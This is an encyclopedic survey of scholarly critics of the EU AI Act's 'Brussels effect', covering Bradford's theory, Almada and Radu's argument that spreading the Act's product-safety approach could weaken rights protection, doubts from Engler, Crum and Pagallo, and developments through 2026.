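# Scholarly critics of the AI Act's "Brussels effect"

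## The Brussels effect and the case that the AI Act would have one

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without a treaty. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). After it began to apply in 2018, companies changed how they handled personal data in countries where it had no force, and governments outside Europe passed privacy laws that resembled it. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the European Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel called for a GDPR for artificial intelligence. The AI Act followed in 2024. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* recounts that the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced that the law could set a global standard.

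Several scholars question the AI Act's Brussels effect. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the Act uses product-safety tools to protect rights, so its spread would weaken that protection. Other critics expect firms and governments to ignore the Act, or think the EU cannot enforce it against firms abroad. All of them are responding to the theory of the Brussels effect, which predates the Act.

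### Bradford's theory

Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term "Brussels effect". Bradford's list of publications (2026) dates the first article on it to 2012 and the book *The Brussels Effect* to 2020. Besides data protection, Bradford traced the effect in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety rules and the policing of hate speech online.

The effect has a de facto and a de jure form. In the de facto Brussels effect, firms follow EU rules worldwide because one product line costs less than several. Suppose a social network has users in Germany and Brazil. It must obey the GDPR for its German users. It could build a looser system for the Brazilians, but then it would have to sort users by location, maintain two sets of code and train its staff in both. If that costs more than giving Brazilians the European protections, the company extends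 the protections to them, even though no Brazilian law requires it.

In the de jure Brussels effect, governments outside the EU write rules modelled on EU law. The de facto effect can make this more likely, because a company that already follows the European rule everywhere loses little when its own government adopts a similar one.

Bradford's theory sets out five conditions for firms to apply EU rules abroad. The article *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* restates them in its account of the Act, with data protection as the example for each.

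- The EU market must be so large that firms would sooner comply than leave. Few global technology companies can afford to give up their European customers.
- The EU must have the regulatory capacity to design requirements and impose them. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover under the GDPR.
- The rules must be stringent, so that a firm that meets them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too.
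- The target must be inelastic, meaning that regulation does not greatly change demand or drive the activity elsewhere. A social network's European users stay in Europe however strict the privacy rules become, whereas an investment fund can move its money.
- The product must be non-divisible: the firm cannot, or cannot cheaply, make one version for the EU and another for elsewhere.

A big market with capable regulators and strict rules will get a firm to comply in Europe, but only non-divisibility, the cost of keeping two versions, gives it a reason to follow the same rules in Brazil. That cost varies even within data protection. In an interview with the consultancy Sogeti, Bradford mentions social media companies that switched off certain features only in Europe to comply with EU law.

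Writers often use the term for any kind of European influence, and the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf objects to this. In *EU AI Act*, he separates four channels. Some EU laws apply directly to companies outside the EU and carry penalties. Foreign legislatures may copy an EU law, as Greenleaf suggests Chile might with the AI Act. Market forces may lead companies to adopt EU rules for their worldwide operations, which is the channel Bradford's theory made famous. Finally, EU standards can enter international agreements, or the technical standards of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and reach national law from there.

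Confusing these channels makes the evidence for a Brussels effect look stronger than it is. The AI Act applies to some firms abroad when people in the EU use their systems' output. A Californian firm that complies for that reason is obeying a law that binds it, and its compliance counts towards a Brussels effect only if it treats customers outside the EU the same way. Greenleaf also points out that legislatures abroad copied the GDPR when they modelled their own laws on it. These laws do not by themselves show that companies export European rules.

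### What the AI Act requires

Under EU law, toys, lifts and medical devices must meet certain requirements before they go on sale, and authorities carry out checks afterwards. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes this product-safety framework as the core of the AI Act, which assigns AI systems to tiers of risk.

The Act prohibits a short list of uses. Examples in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* include certain kinds of social scoring, and systems that detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

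High-risk AI systems are the tier below the prohibitions, and their intended use makes them subject to the Act's detailed requirements. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used in one of eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, keep logs, control data quality and make human oversight possible. It must also register the system and write instructions for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

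Chatbots and generators of synthetic images or text have lighter disclosure duties. All other systems have no obligations, and when the Act was proposed, they were expected to make up 85 per cent of the total.

For most of the uses in Annex III, providers assess their own systems. Article 43 of the Act reserves outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need it under other laws. Providers can work from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

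The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce their models' systemic risks. Most of these developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do so. The Commission's AI Office can demand information about a model or access to it, and can order the developer to withdraw it from the market.

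Under Article 99 of the EU's AI Act (2024), a firm that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. Developers of general-purpose models also face fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover.

### What applies in December 2026

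The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with staggered dates for its parts, and in 2026 the EU moved several of those dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July. Lawmakers explained in its preamble that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment procedures. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for the changes, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

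With the amendments, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs as follows:

| Rules | Start date | Applicable in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for some duties on older generators of synthetic content | Yes |
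| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk systems in the areas of Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The high-risk rules had been due in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. Because of the delay, a company that sells hiring software in December 2026 does not yet have to meet them. If its product is on the market before December 2027, it will stay exempt unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

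The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff in AI. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support it. But the Omnibus strengthened central enforcement. The AI Office gained sole charge of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a firm's average daily income or turnover.

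The postponement removes much of the evidence that could show whether the Act has a Brussels effect. Firms cannot yet show whether they would follow the high-risk requirements abroad, because those requirements do not yet bind them in the EU. Of the rules that shape how a company builds its product, those on general-purpose models have applied the longest, for sixteen months.

### The forecast of 2022

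The most detailed case for a Brussels effect dates from August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's conditions one by one to AI products and requirements. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would probably spread, through both companies and foreign legislation.

They found the market conditions favourable. Multinational firms supply much of the world's AI, and the EU is too large a market for them to abandon. The Act would be stricter than other countries' rules on at least some points. They rated the EU's regulatory capacity high, and thought buyers elsewhere might take compliance as a sign that a product was trustworthy. They also expected that, for some of the affected products, moderate changes in price or quality would not drive many customers away.

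Siegmann and Anderljung's argument about divisibility is the most specific to AI. A developer that wants to sell both a compliant and a non-compliant version of a system may have to change something fundamental early in development, which they call "early forking", and then maintain two technology stacks. A firm that has already paid for the compliant version can often save money by selling it everywhere.

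This reasoning led them to expect different results for different parts of the Act. Among high-risk systems, which they put at 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, they thought a de facto effect particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric categorisation. They expected large American technology companies to be the most likely to apply the rules outside Europe. The requirements they thought most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Several of these affect how a company organises its work, and a developer that has already kept records and tested for risks while building a system gains little by discarding the results for customers outside Europe.

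They expected less of a Brussels effect for creditworthiness assessment and various government uses, because those markets are more regional. A firm that already builds a separate credit model for each country saves nothing by making them all follow EU rules. They saw a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content would spread, since removing the labels elsewhere could come to look dishonest. They gave the prohibitions only a small chance of changing products outside the EU. For instance, the ban on subliminal techniques might alter the design of recommender systems, and the limits on police use of facial recognition might influence norms abroad.

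Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways the Act could influence legislation elsewhere. Governments might copy it because they thought it good, or encounter its ideas in international negotiations. They might also adopt similar rules because their companies already complied, or because the EU attached conditions to trade. Siegmann and Anderljung thought countries that trade heavily with the EU were the most likely to follow. They considered China more likely to do so than the United States because it had borrowed from EU law before, although they did not expect it to protect individuals against the state's own use of AI. They also saw no strong rival to the EU's influence. The United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules, and companies already made separate products for the Chinese market, so Chinese rules had little effect on what they sold elsewhere.

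The optimists' case is strongest for general-purpose models, and this part of it has grown stronger since 2022. The Commission's proposal did not class foundation models, the forerunners of the Act's general-purpose models, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung nevertheless thought there might be a de facto effect for such models, and noted that rules for them might be added, which lawmakers later did. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, and sells access to it around the world. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies to the model itself, so a second, less carefully tested model for customers outside Europe would save little. The signatures on the code of practice are encouraging for the optimists, but they show only that developers intend to comply in Europe, and a developer can still release a model late in the EU or not at all.

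Later events have given less support to their confidence in the EU's regulatory capacity. They expected the EU's drafting skill to make the rules easier to enforce and less cumbersome to follow. Four years later, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because the standards were not ready.

### Bradford on the AI Act

Bradford turned to AI in 2023, with the book *Digital Empires* and an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the race to regulate the technology. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* lists Bradford's work of that year among the writings that suggested the Act could have a Brussels effect. Bradford later recalled in the Sogeti interview that the world had seemed at the time to be moving towards stricter digital rules, with the EU leading, and that even the United States under President Biden had at first leaned that way.

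By August 2025 the American government had retreated from AI governance. Bradford (2025) called this a blow but also an opportunity for Europe to take the lead, and noted that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on their own AI laws.

Bradford was gloomier in the interview with Sogeti, given while the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal: "I think the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us." She blamed American hostility to foreign regulation of American companies and a growing belief within Europe that strict rules hurt competitiveness. She does not share that belief, and attributes Europe's lag in technology to other causes, such as its fragmented digital market and shallow capital markets. She thought reopening the AI Act so soon risked the EU's credibility while many governments were drafting their own rules and watching what Europe did.

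Bradford also described how firms' incentives had changed. Companies used to adopt the toughest standard everywhere to keep things simple, but now "the toughest standard might earn them punishment elsewhere". A platform that removes hate speech to satisfy European law, for example, may provoke a political backlash if it does the same in the United States. Bradford's original theory compared the cost of two versions of a product with the cost of one. If a government abroad penalises firms for following European rules, a single version becomes more expensive, and some firms may pay for separate regional versions that they would once have avoided, even when the product is expensive to divide.

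## Almada and Radu: the Act's spread could weaken the protection of rights

In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (*German Law Journal*, 2024), Almada and Radu expect the AI Act to have a limited Brussels effect, but they object to the approach it would spread. They argue that the Act protects rights with methods the EU developed for checking products, and that these methods miss many of the ways AI can harm fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Firms and governments that adopt the Act as their standard would also adopt its gaps. Almada and Radu call the resulting loss of protection the Brussels side-effect.

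### Why the EU chose product safety

The EU can pass laws only where its member states have given it the power to do so, and protecting fundamental rights is not in itself one of those powers. Lawmakers therefore based most of the AI Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to align national rules to support its internal market. A few provisions, such as those on real-time biometric identification by the police, rest on a separate power over personal data.

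Lawmakers chose to write the AI Act as a product-safety law, though Article 114 did not oblige them to. Almada and Radu point out that the EU has many ways of harmonising national rules, and they consider the choice reasoned. The EU had decades of experience with product safety, and its product rules had already become a global standard. Many providers of AI systems already had to follow those rules. The product-safety framework also has procedures for coordination between national authorities, which might help the AI Act avoid the GDPR's enforcement problems.

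### What product-safety methods miss

Product-safety law measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harmful event by its severity, and the AI Act defines risk in the same terms. This works well for a toaster, because engineers can count fires and estimate the damage, but Almada and Radu think it is a poor way to assess harm to rights. They argue that some aspects of a right have no numerical value, citing the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who describes privacy as the protection of an "incomputable self". Other harms come from practices that do little damage each time but a great deal in total.

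A harm of this kind can pass an assessment. Suppose a company sells a filter that reads CVs and picks candidates for interview. It picks 20 out of every 100 applications from men, and 18 out of every 100 equally good applications from women. The company scores severity from 1 to 5, and gives a missed interview a 1 because the applicant can apply elsewhere. The likelihood that a woman's application fails because of the bias is 0.02, so the risk is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The company redesigns its products only when a risk reaches 0.1, so it leaves the filter as it is.

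Now suppose 100,000 women each send 50 applications to employers that use the filter. Each can expect nine interviews instead of ten. Together they lose 100,000 interviews and, if one interview in ten leads to a job offer, 10,000 offers. None of them can tell which rejections the filter caused. The equality committee of PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge".

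The multiplication is only part of the problem. The company's formula would have given a high score if the company had treated the 100,000 lost interviews as one severe harm. But to do that, it would have had to look beyond the single decision and beyond its own product. If the employers had bought filters from twenty companies, all with the same slight bias, none of those companies would have seen the total number of lost interviews.

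Hiring is on the Annex III list, so the filter in the example is a high-risk system, and its provider must manage the risks but need not eliminate them. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the provider identifies risks, applies controls and leaves the "residual risk" it judges acceptable, an approach that is normal in product-safety law but would be unusual in a bill of rights. Only a narrow class of deployers, including public bodies, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a system, so an ordinary private employer does not have to.

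Providers also have less established practice to draw on than makers of household appliances do. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the management of risks to fundamental rights as immature compared with that of health and safety risks.

Almada and Radu also object to how the Act settles who decides what rights require. It states its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms, and providers have to turn them into software. Rules that call for judgement are hard to express in code, and if a provider builds a misreading into a large system, correcting it can take a long time. Harmonised standards could guide providers, but private or semi-private bodies write them in technical language, usually without public participation. Almada and Radu report considerable doubts about whether such bodies can legitimately settle questions about fundamental rights.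 Kaminski and Selbst share the concern. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law surrounding softer technical standards, and see this structure as a threat to both the Act's substance and its legitimacy.

In *The EU AI Act* (2025), Almada and the law professor Nicolas Petit argue that the Act combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights, and that the combination can fail if it does not allow for the structural differences between them. In an earlier version of the article, they compared the Act to a medley and warned that it might deliver too little of both. On that view, a country that copied the Act could end up with weak safety rules and weak rights.

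### Which parts would spread

To work out what would spread, Almada and Radu apply Bradford's five conditions. They think the EU easily meets those on market size and regulatory capacity. OpenAI's chief executive suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU because of the Act, and withdrew the threat the same week. The EU has also recruited AI experts and can draw on its long experience of enforcing product rules. The other conditions give different results for different parts of the Act:

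| Part of the Act | Is it stricter than rules elsewhere? | Would firms keep to one version? | Brussels effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Yes | No, they can go on selling the systems where these are legal | Unlikely through the market alone |
| High-risk systems | Yes, on matters that product safety covers | Often, but seldom for custom-made or public-sector systems | Likely for some systems |
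| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | Usually, because a second version is expensive | Likely |
| Other systems | Not always; China has stricter rules for recommender systems | Sometimes, if they depend on a general-purpose model that complies | Unlikely |

Firms cannot escape the Act just by moving abroad, but they can sometimes avoid its high-risk rules. A provider can declare that its Annex III system poses no high risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons, but no authority has to approve them. Developers of general-purpose models have much less discretion, because whether a model counts as a systemic risk depends on a Commission decision or a threshold such as the amount of computing power used in training.

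Non-divisibility also affects smaller firms, because most of them build their products on a large developer's model. They cannot make a separate European version of a model they do not control.

Almada and Radu worked from the compromise text of early 2024, which lawmakers later renumbered. The exemption they cite as Article 6(2a) is Article 6(3) of the final Act, and the transparency rules they cite as Article 52 are now in Article 50.

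### How weaker protection would follow

Almada and Radu think the side-effect is more likely to come from firms than from governments. The EU has a reputation for strict rules, so providers, their customers and the public will tend to believe that a system that meets EU standards is also safe for rights. Developers will concentrate on the requirements they must prove they meet and give less attention to vaguer aims. An employer outside the EU that bought the invented hiring filter might see its European paperwork and never test it for bias. Such problems may come to light only after people have been harmed.

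Governments could do similar damage by copying the Act. Most countries' powers are not limited in the way the EU's are, so they could protect rights directly or add such protection to product rules. But regulating AI takes technical knowledge that many governments lack. Some will choose simpler rules they can manage, and others may leave the difficult work to the EU and adopt the Act. Those that adopt it would have a law shaped in large part by limits on the EU's powers that do not apply to them.

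Almada and Radu argue that the EU has a duty to consider what its laws do elsewhere, because the EU treaties require it to promote its values in its relations with the wider world and because it presented the AI Act as a way of doing so.

### The Council of Europe treaty

Almada and Radu saw a possible remedy in a treaty that the Council of Europe was negotiating. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, whose 46 members include all the EU's member states. The December 2023 draft set out principles for every use of AI within the treaty's scope, with risks assessed afterwards. The AI Act starts with a system's risk category, which determines the rules that apply to it. The Council was also preparing a method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that provided for remedies and regular monitoring.

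They feared that the EU would waste this opportunity. In its 2022 draft negotiating instructions, the Commission called for a risk-based treaty that was fully compatible with the AI Act and gave an important role to technical standards and certification. The EU exerts this kind of pressure through negotiation, so it is not a Brussels effect, but Almada and Radu thought the two were connected. A treaty modelled on the Act would remove a rival to it, and the expectation that the Act would become a global standard strengthened the EU's negotiating position.

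The final treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, kept more of the rights-based approach than Almada and Radu had feared. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries that join must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, protect their democratic institutions, and adopt measures on dignity, transparency and accountability. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the Convention also requires remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, repeated risk assessments, and consideration of bans on some uses. It does not expressly regulate the economic and market side of AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024).

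Other parts of the Convention are closer to the Act, or weaker. Countries must grade their measures by the "severity and probability" of harm, the two quantities in the product-safety formula. The main obligations cover public authorities and companies that act for them. For all other companies, each country may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The EU does not seem to be responsible for this choice. Almada and Radu cite a news report that it was preparing to resist an exemption for the private sector. National defence is outside the Convention, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

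Within the EU, however, events have largely borne out their fear. When the EU signed the Convention, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "the European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported. The Commission then proposed that the EU carry out the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, and based the proposal on Article 114. On ratifying the Convention in May 2026, the EU declared that it would apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act. Inside the EU, the Convention therefore does little to make up for the Act's shortcomings. Countries outside the EU can apply it differently. Norway, for instance, declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies, and its declaration did not mention the AI Act.

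The Convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The Convention needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. The EU is not a member, so the Convention still needed at least four more ratifications, including three by Council members.

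### What a copied Act would lack

A country that copied the AI Act would not automatically get the other EU laws the Act relies on. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, reaches this conclusion by checking the Act against nine kinds of malicious use. It finds that the Act extensively covers only one of these, state surveillance and oppression. The Act partly covers disinformation, abusive content, fraud and cyberattacks. It has almost nothing specific on biological and chemical weapons, deliberately destructive AI agents, autonomous weapons or the concentration of power.

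EU lawmakers left many of these gaps on purpose, because other laws already dealt with the problems. For example, the Digital Services Act covers some forms of online manipulation, and the Digital Markets Act covers some abuses of corporate power. That makes sense within the EU, but Elcano doubts that other countries will want to import all of these laws. It concludes that the AI Act "cannot be exported in its current form". The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes has since narrowed one of the gaps.

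Elcano's test concerns people who set out to do harm, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary discrimination. In the EU, a woman disadvantaged by the invented filter can rely on equality law and data protection law as well as the AI Act. The Commission pointed to those two other bodies of law when it argued that the Convention fits with existing EU law. In a country that copied only the AI Act and had weak equality law, she would depend on the Act's product rules.

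Elcano thinks the Act's gaps will make it less attractive as a model, while Almada and Radu expect parts of it to spread despite them. Together, their findings suggest that market forces are least likely to spread the bans on practices such as social scoring and predictive policing, even though these bans are among the Act's most direct protections for rights.

### How well the argument holds up

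The Act could spread despite protecting rights too weakly, even though Bradford's theory requires strict rules. Its testing and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems can be strict enough to become the standard that firms follow, yet not cover harms outside its definition of risk. Almada and Radu therefore want scholars to distinguish the spread of a law from the spread of its goals. Bradford offered the Brussels effect as an alternative to a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by loosening their rules, but in this case strict rules could themselves lead to weaker protection.

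This defence also limits the harm the side-effect can do. If a country already protects job applicants against discrimination, a firm that meets EU standards must still obey that country's law, so the danger is greatest where local protection is weak.

But in those places even a flawed copy of the Act may be better than no AI law. Without any law, the company in the example might never have measured how its filter treated women. A copy of the Act would require it to look for risks and keep records that a regulator or court could use later. Almada and Radu's argument is stronger if the copy replaces a rights-based law that the country would otherwise have passed, since a government that believes it has dealt with AI may not return to the subject for years. But Almada and Radu infer this danger from the Act's design and do not document a country where protection has declined. Firms cannot yet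 supply evidence about the high-risk rules either, because those rules have been postponed.

The product-safety criticism also fits some parts of the Act better than others. Kaminski and Selbst note that the rules on general-purpose models depart from the product-safety framework, and these are among the rules most likely to spread. The Act also gives individuals some remedies, including rights to obtain information and to complain to an authority.

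Governments can also borrow from the Act and add the rights it lacks. Brazil's AI bill, No. 2338 of 2023, proposes individual rights that apply beyond high-risk systems, and Almada and Radu describe its approach as mostly rights-based. If it became law, a company could not satisfy it just by meeting the EU's technical requirements. The bill shows that a legislature can depart from the European model when it has the will and the expertise. It is less reassuring about governments that lack expertise, which Almada and Radu expect to copy the Act as it stands.

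## Doubts that firms and governments will follow the Act

Almada and Radu worry about what would happen if the AI Act spread, but other scholars doubt that it will spread far. They argue that firms can often sell a different product outside Europe, and that few governments will want to copy such a complicated law.

### Which products firms can divide

In 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, Alex Engler predicted in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that manufacturers of regulated products, such as medical devices and industrial robots, would follow the EU's rules worldwide, since a second version of a product would need its own production line and safety tests. But he did not think the EU would write those rules alone, because foreign companies and governments have a say in the international standards bodies that work closely with the European ones.

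For AI used in hiring, education and similar services, Engler distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a network of users that crosses borders, so the company would struggle to separate a European part and would probably apply the EU's requirements to the whole platform. By contrast, a developer that screens CVs for a multinational employer already builds separate models for different jobs, languages and regions, and has to follow the Act only for those used in the EU. It might keep logs everywhere, since the code is easy to reuse, but skip the expensive work outside the EU, such as cleaning data, testing models and providing human oversight.

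Engler expected chatbot disclosure to spread across websites because adding a notice is trivial. But phone apps often come in national versions, so he thought their makers might add the notice only in Europe.

Ben Crum, of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, doubts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did. He argues that the GDPR spread through a few large internet platforms, which benefit from having all their users on one network. He sees AI applications as more like plug-ins, because a customer can replace one model with another fairly easily. He therefore expects a fragmented market in which software developers, carmakers and other intermediaries adapt AI to their own customers. Governments, he adds, will buy many of the largest systems and can specify what they want. He concludes that AI applications are "far from non-divisible", meaning that firms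 can offer different versions in different markets.

Crum and Engler disagree about physical products. Crum thinks firms can easily vary the AI in cars and medical technology, while Engler thinks makers of products such as medical devices and vehicles will want to avoid variation. Each may be right about different requirements. A carmaker can easily change a software setting for each country. But if the EU requires better training data, the carmaker has to change how it develops the system, and it gains little by using worse data for cars sold elsewhere.

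The main reply to Crum concerns general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that firms would avoid maintaining two versions of a model when the versions differ from early in development. If a developer spends €1 billion training a model and €10 million on the risk assessments the EU requires, a second model for the rest of the world would cost another €1 billion and save €10 million.

Even when a second model would be too expensive, the developer can still treat markets differently. It can release the same model outside Europe first and finish the European assessments later, or it can switch off a feature for European users.

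The Act also places many duties on companies that build products with these models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a company takes on a provider's obligations if it repurposes another firm's AI system for a high-risk use. A recruitment firm that builds a CV filter on a general-purpose model would have to meet the high-risk requirements itself, and it could choose to do so only for its European customers, even though the underlying model might follow EU rules everywhere.

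### What firms did in 2025 and 2026

The code of practice for general-purpose models was an early test of whether developers would cooperate. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code restricted innovation. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. TechInformed also found no Chinese company on the list.

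An early version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. A later version has 21, because eight small firms have left the list and one has joined. The large developers that signed are still on it.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines in Europe. Developers therefore had reason to sign regardless of their plans for customers elsewhere, so signing is weak evidence of what they do outside Europe. Meta's refusal is equally weak evidence, since the law binds it in Europe with or without the code.

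Some firms have kept products out of the EU. OpenEvidence, an American company that makes a medical AI tool, withdrew from the EU and the UK, citing regulatory risk, according to the FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026). The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it cannot fully explain the withdrawal. Meta treated Europe differently through licence terms, without needing to train a separate European model. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied companies based in the EU the right to build on its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

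Other EU laws also lead firms to hold products back. In 2024, Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and released them there in April 2025. ECIPE's *Should the EU Pause Its AI Act?* points out that firms have cited both that law and the Data Act as reasons to keep new AI services out of the European market. These cases count against Bradford's assumption that firms will always comply to keep their European customers, but most are weak evidence about the AI Act in particular.

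Firms that changed a product worldwide because of the Act are harder to find. OpenAI came close in July 2026, when it explained how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But OpenAI and Anthropic had both published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Act became law, so a company's practices may match the code without having changed to comply with it.

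Enforcement could produce clearer evidence. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If either company changed a model in response and gave the changed version to all its customers, that would be a de facto Brussels effect.

In *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, Musthafa and Arundhati (2025) say the effect already exists. They write that global companies, including American and Chinese ones, comply with the Act to gain access to the European market. But compliance within Europe is not by itself a Brussels effect.

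### Whether the Act is too confusing to copy

Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, doubts that governments will follow the EU. Crum summarises Pagallo's paper *Why the AI Act Won't Trigger a Brussels Effect* as arguing that the Act is ambiguous and that technology may soon outpace it. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, reports that Pagallo blames a "patchwork effect". The Act combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. If EU lawyers struggle to interpret it, regulators elsewhere who want a ready-made law will look for something simpler.

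Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, explains how the Act became so complicated. In 2021 the Commission proposed a "single future-proof definition" of AI and sorted systems by their use, whatever the technology. ChatGPT did not fit, because people could use it for almost anything. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, and the final Act has five definitions instead of one. It also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly the amount Pagallo gives for GPT-4. He calls the outcome "a legal monster" and expects lawmakers to revise it too often as the technology changes.

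Pagallo cites two precedents for this. The EU adopted rules on electronic money in 2000, but services such as PayPal made them obsolete, and lawmakers replaced them in 2009. The EU's rules on drones had a similar history.

The Digital Omnibus partly confirms his prediction, since lawmakers amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force. However, of its changes, only the new ban on sexual deepfakes looks like a response to technology. Frequent amendment is still a problem for countries that copy the Act, because they must either follow each change or keep an outdated version.

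But a government does not have to copy the whole statute. In a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025), the law professor Tobias Mahler also describes the Act's approach to risk as a patchwork. He finds it somewhat inconsistent but also flexible, because lawmakers can fit obligations to different kinds of risk. A country could adopt the list of prohibited practices, which Crum thinks others may well copy, without the rules on standards and market surveillance.

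### Friction and resistance

In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, Almada distinguishes two kinds of obstacle to the Act's spread, friction and active resistance. Friction comes from existing conditions, such as a country's lack of the technical and legal expertise to apply the high-risk rules. Active resistance comes from opponents of the Act's influence, such as businesses that lobby against similar rules or legislators who want a home-grown law for the sake of digital sovereignty.

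Peru shows the effect of friction. Bologa found that Peru had two AI laws modelled on the EU's and seventeen more bills, but analysts warned that it lacked the capacity to enforce them. Brazil has met with resistance, and industry pressure weakened some of the high-risk provisions in its bill. The EU can reduce friction by training foreign regulators or helping to build institutions, but this help is unlikely to persuade a legislature that has decided not to follow the EU's model.

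Almada (2025) adds in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* that the Act depends on institutions other countries do not have. It relies on authorities in 27 member states, European standards bodies and decades of experience with product safety. It also contains political compromises specific to the EU, such as the rules on general-purpose models, which lawmakers negotiated while France and Germany were worried about their own start-ups.

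### Experimentalist governance

Crum thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong model for what will happen. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which several jurisdictions try different rules, with no central rule-setter. Each watches the others' results and borrows what seems to suit its own circumstances. The EU would then learn from other countries as well as influence them.

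Crum finds signs of this approach in the Act itself. Most of its provisions set procedures and leave the content for later. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Crum thinks one of these strategies may eventually prevail over the other. Companies with experience in other markets also help write the codes and standards.

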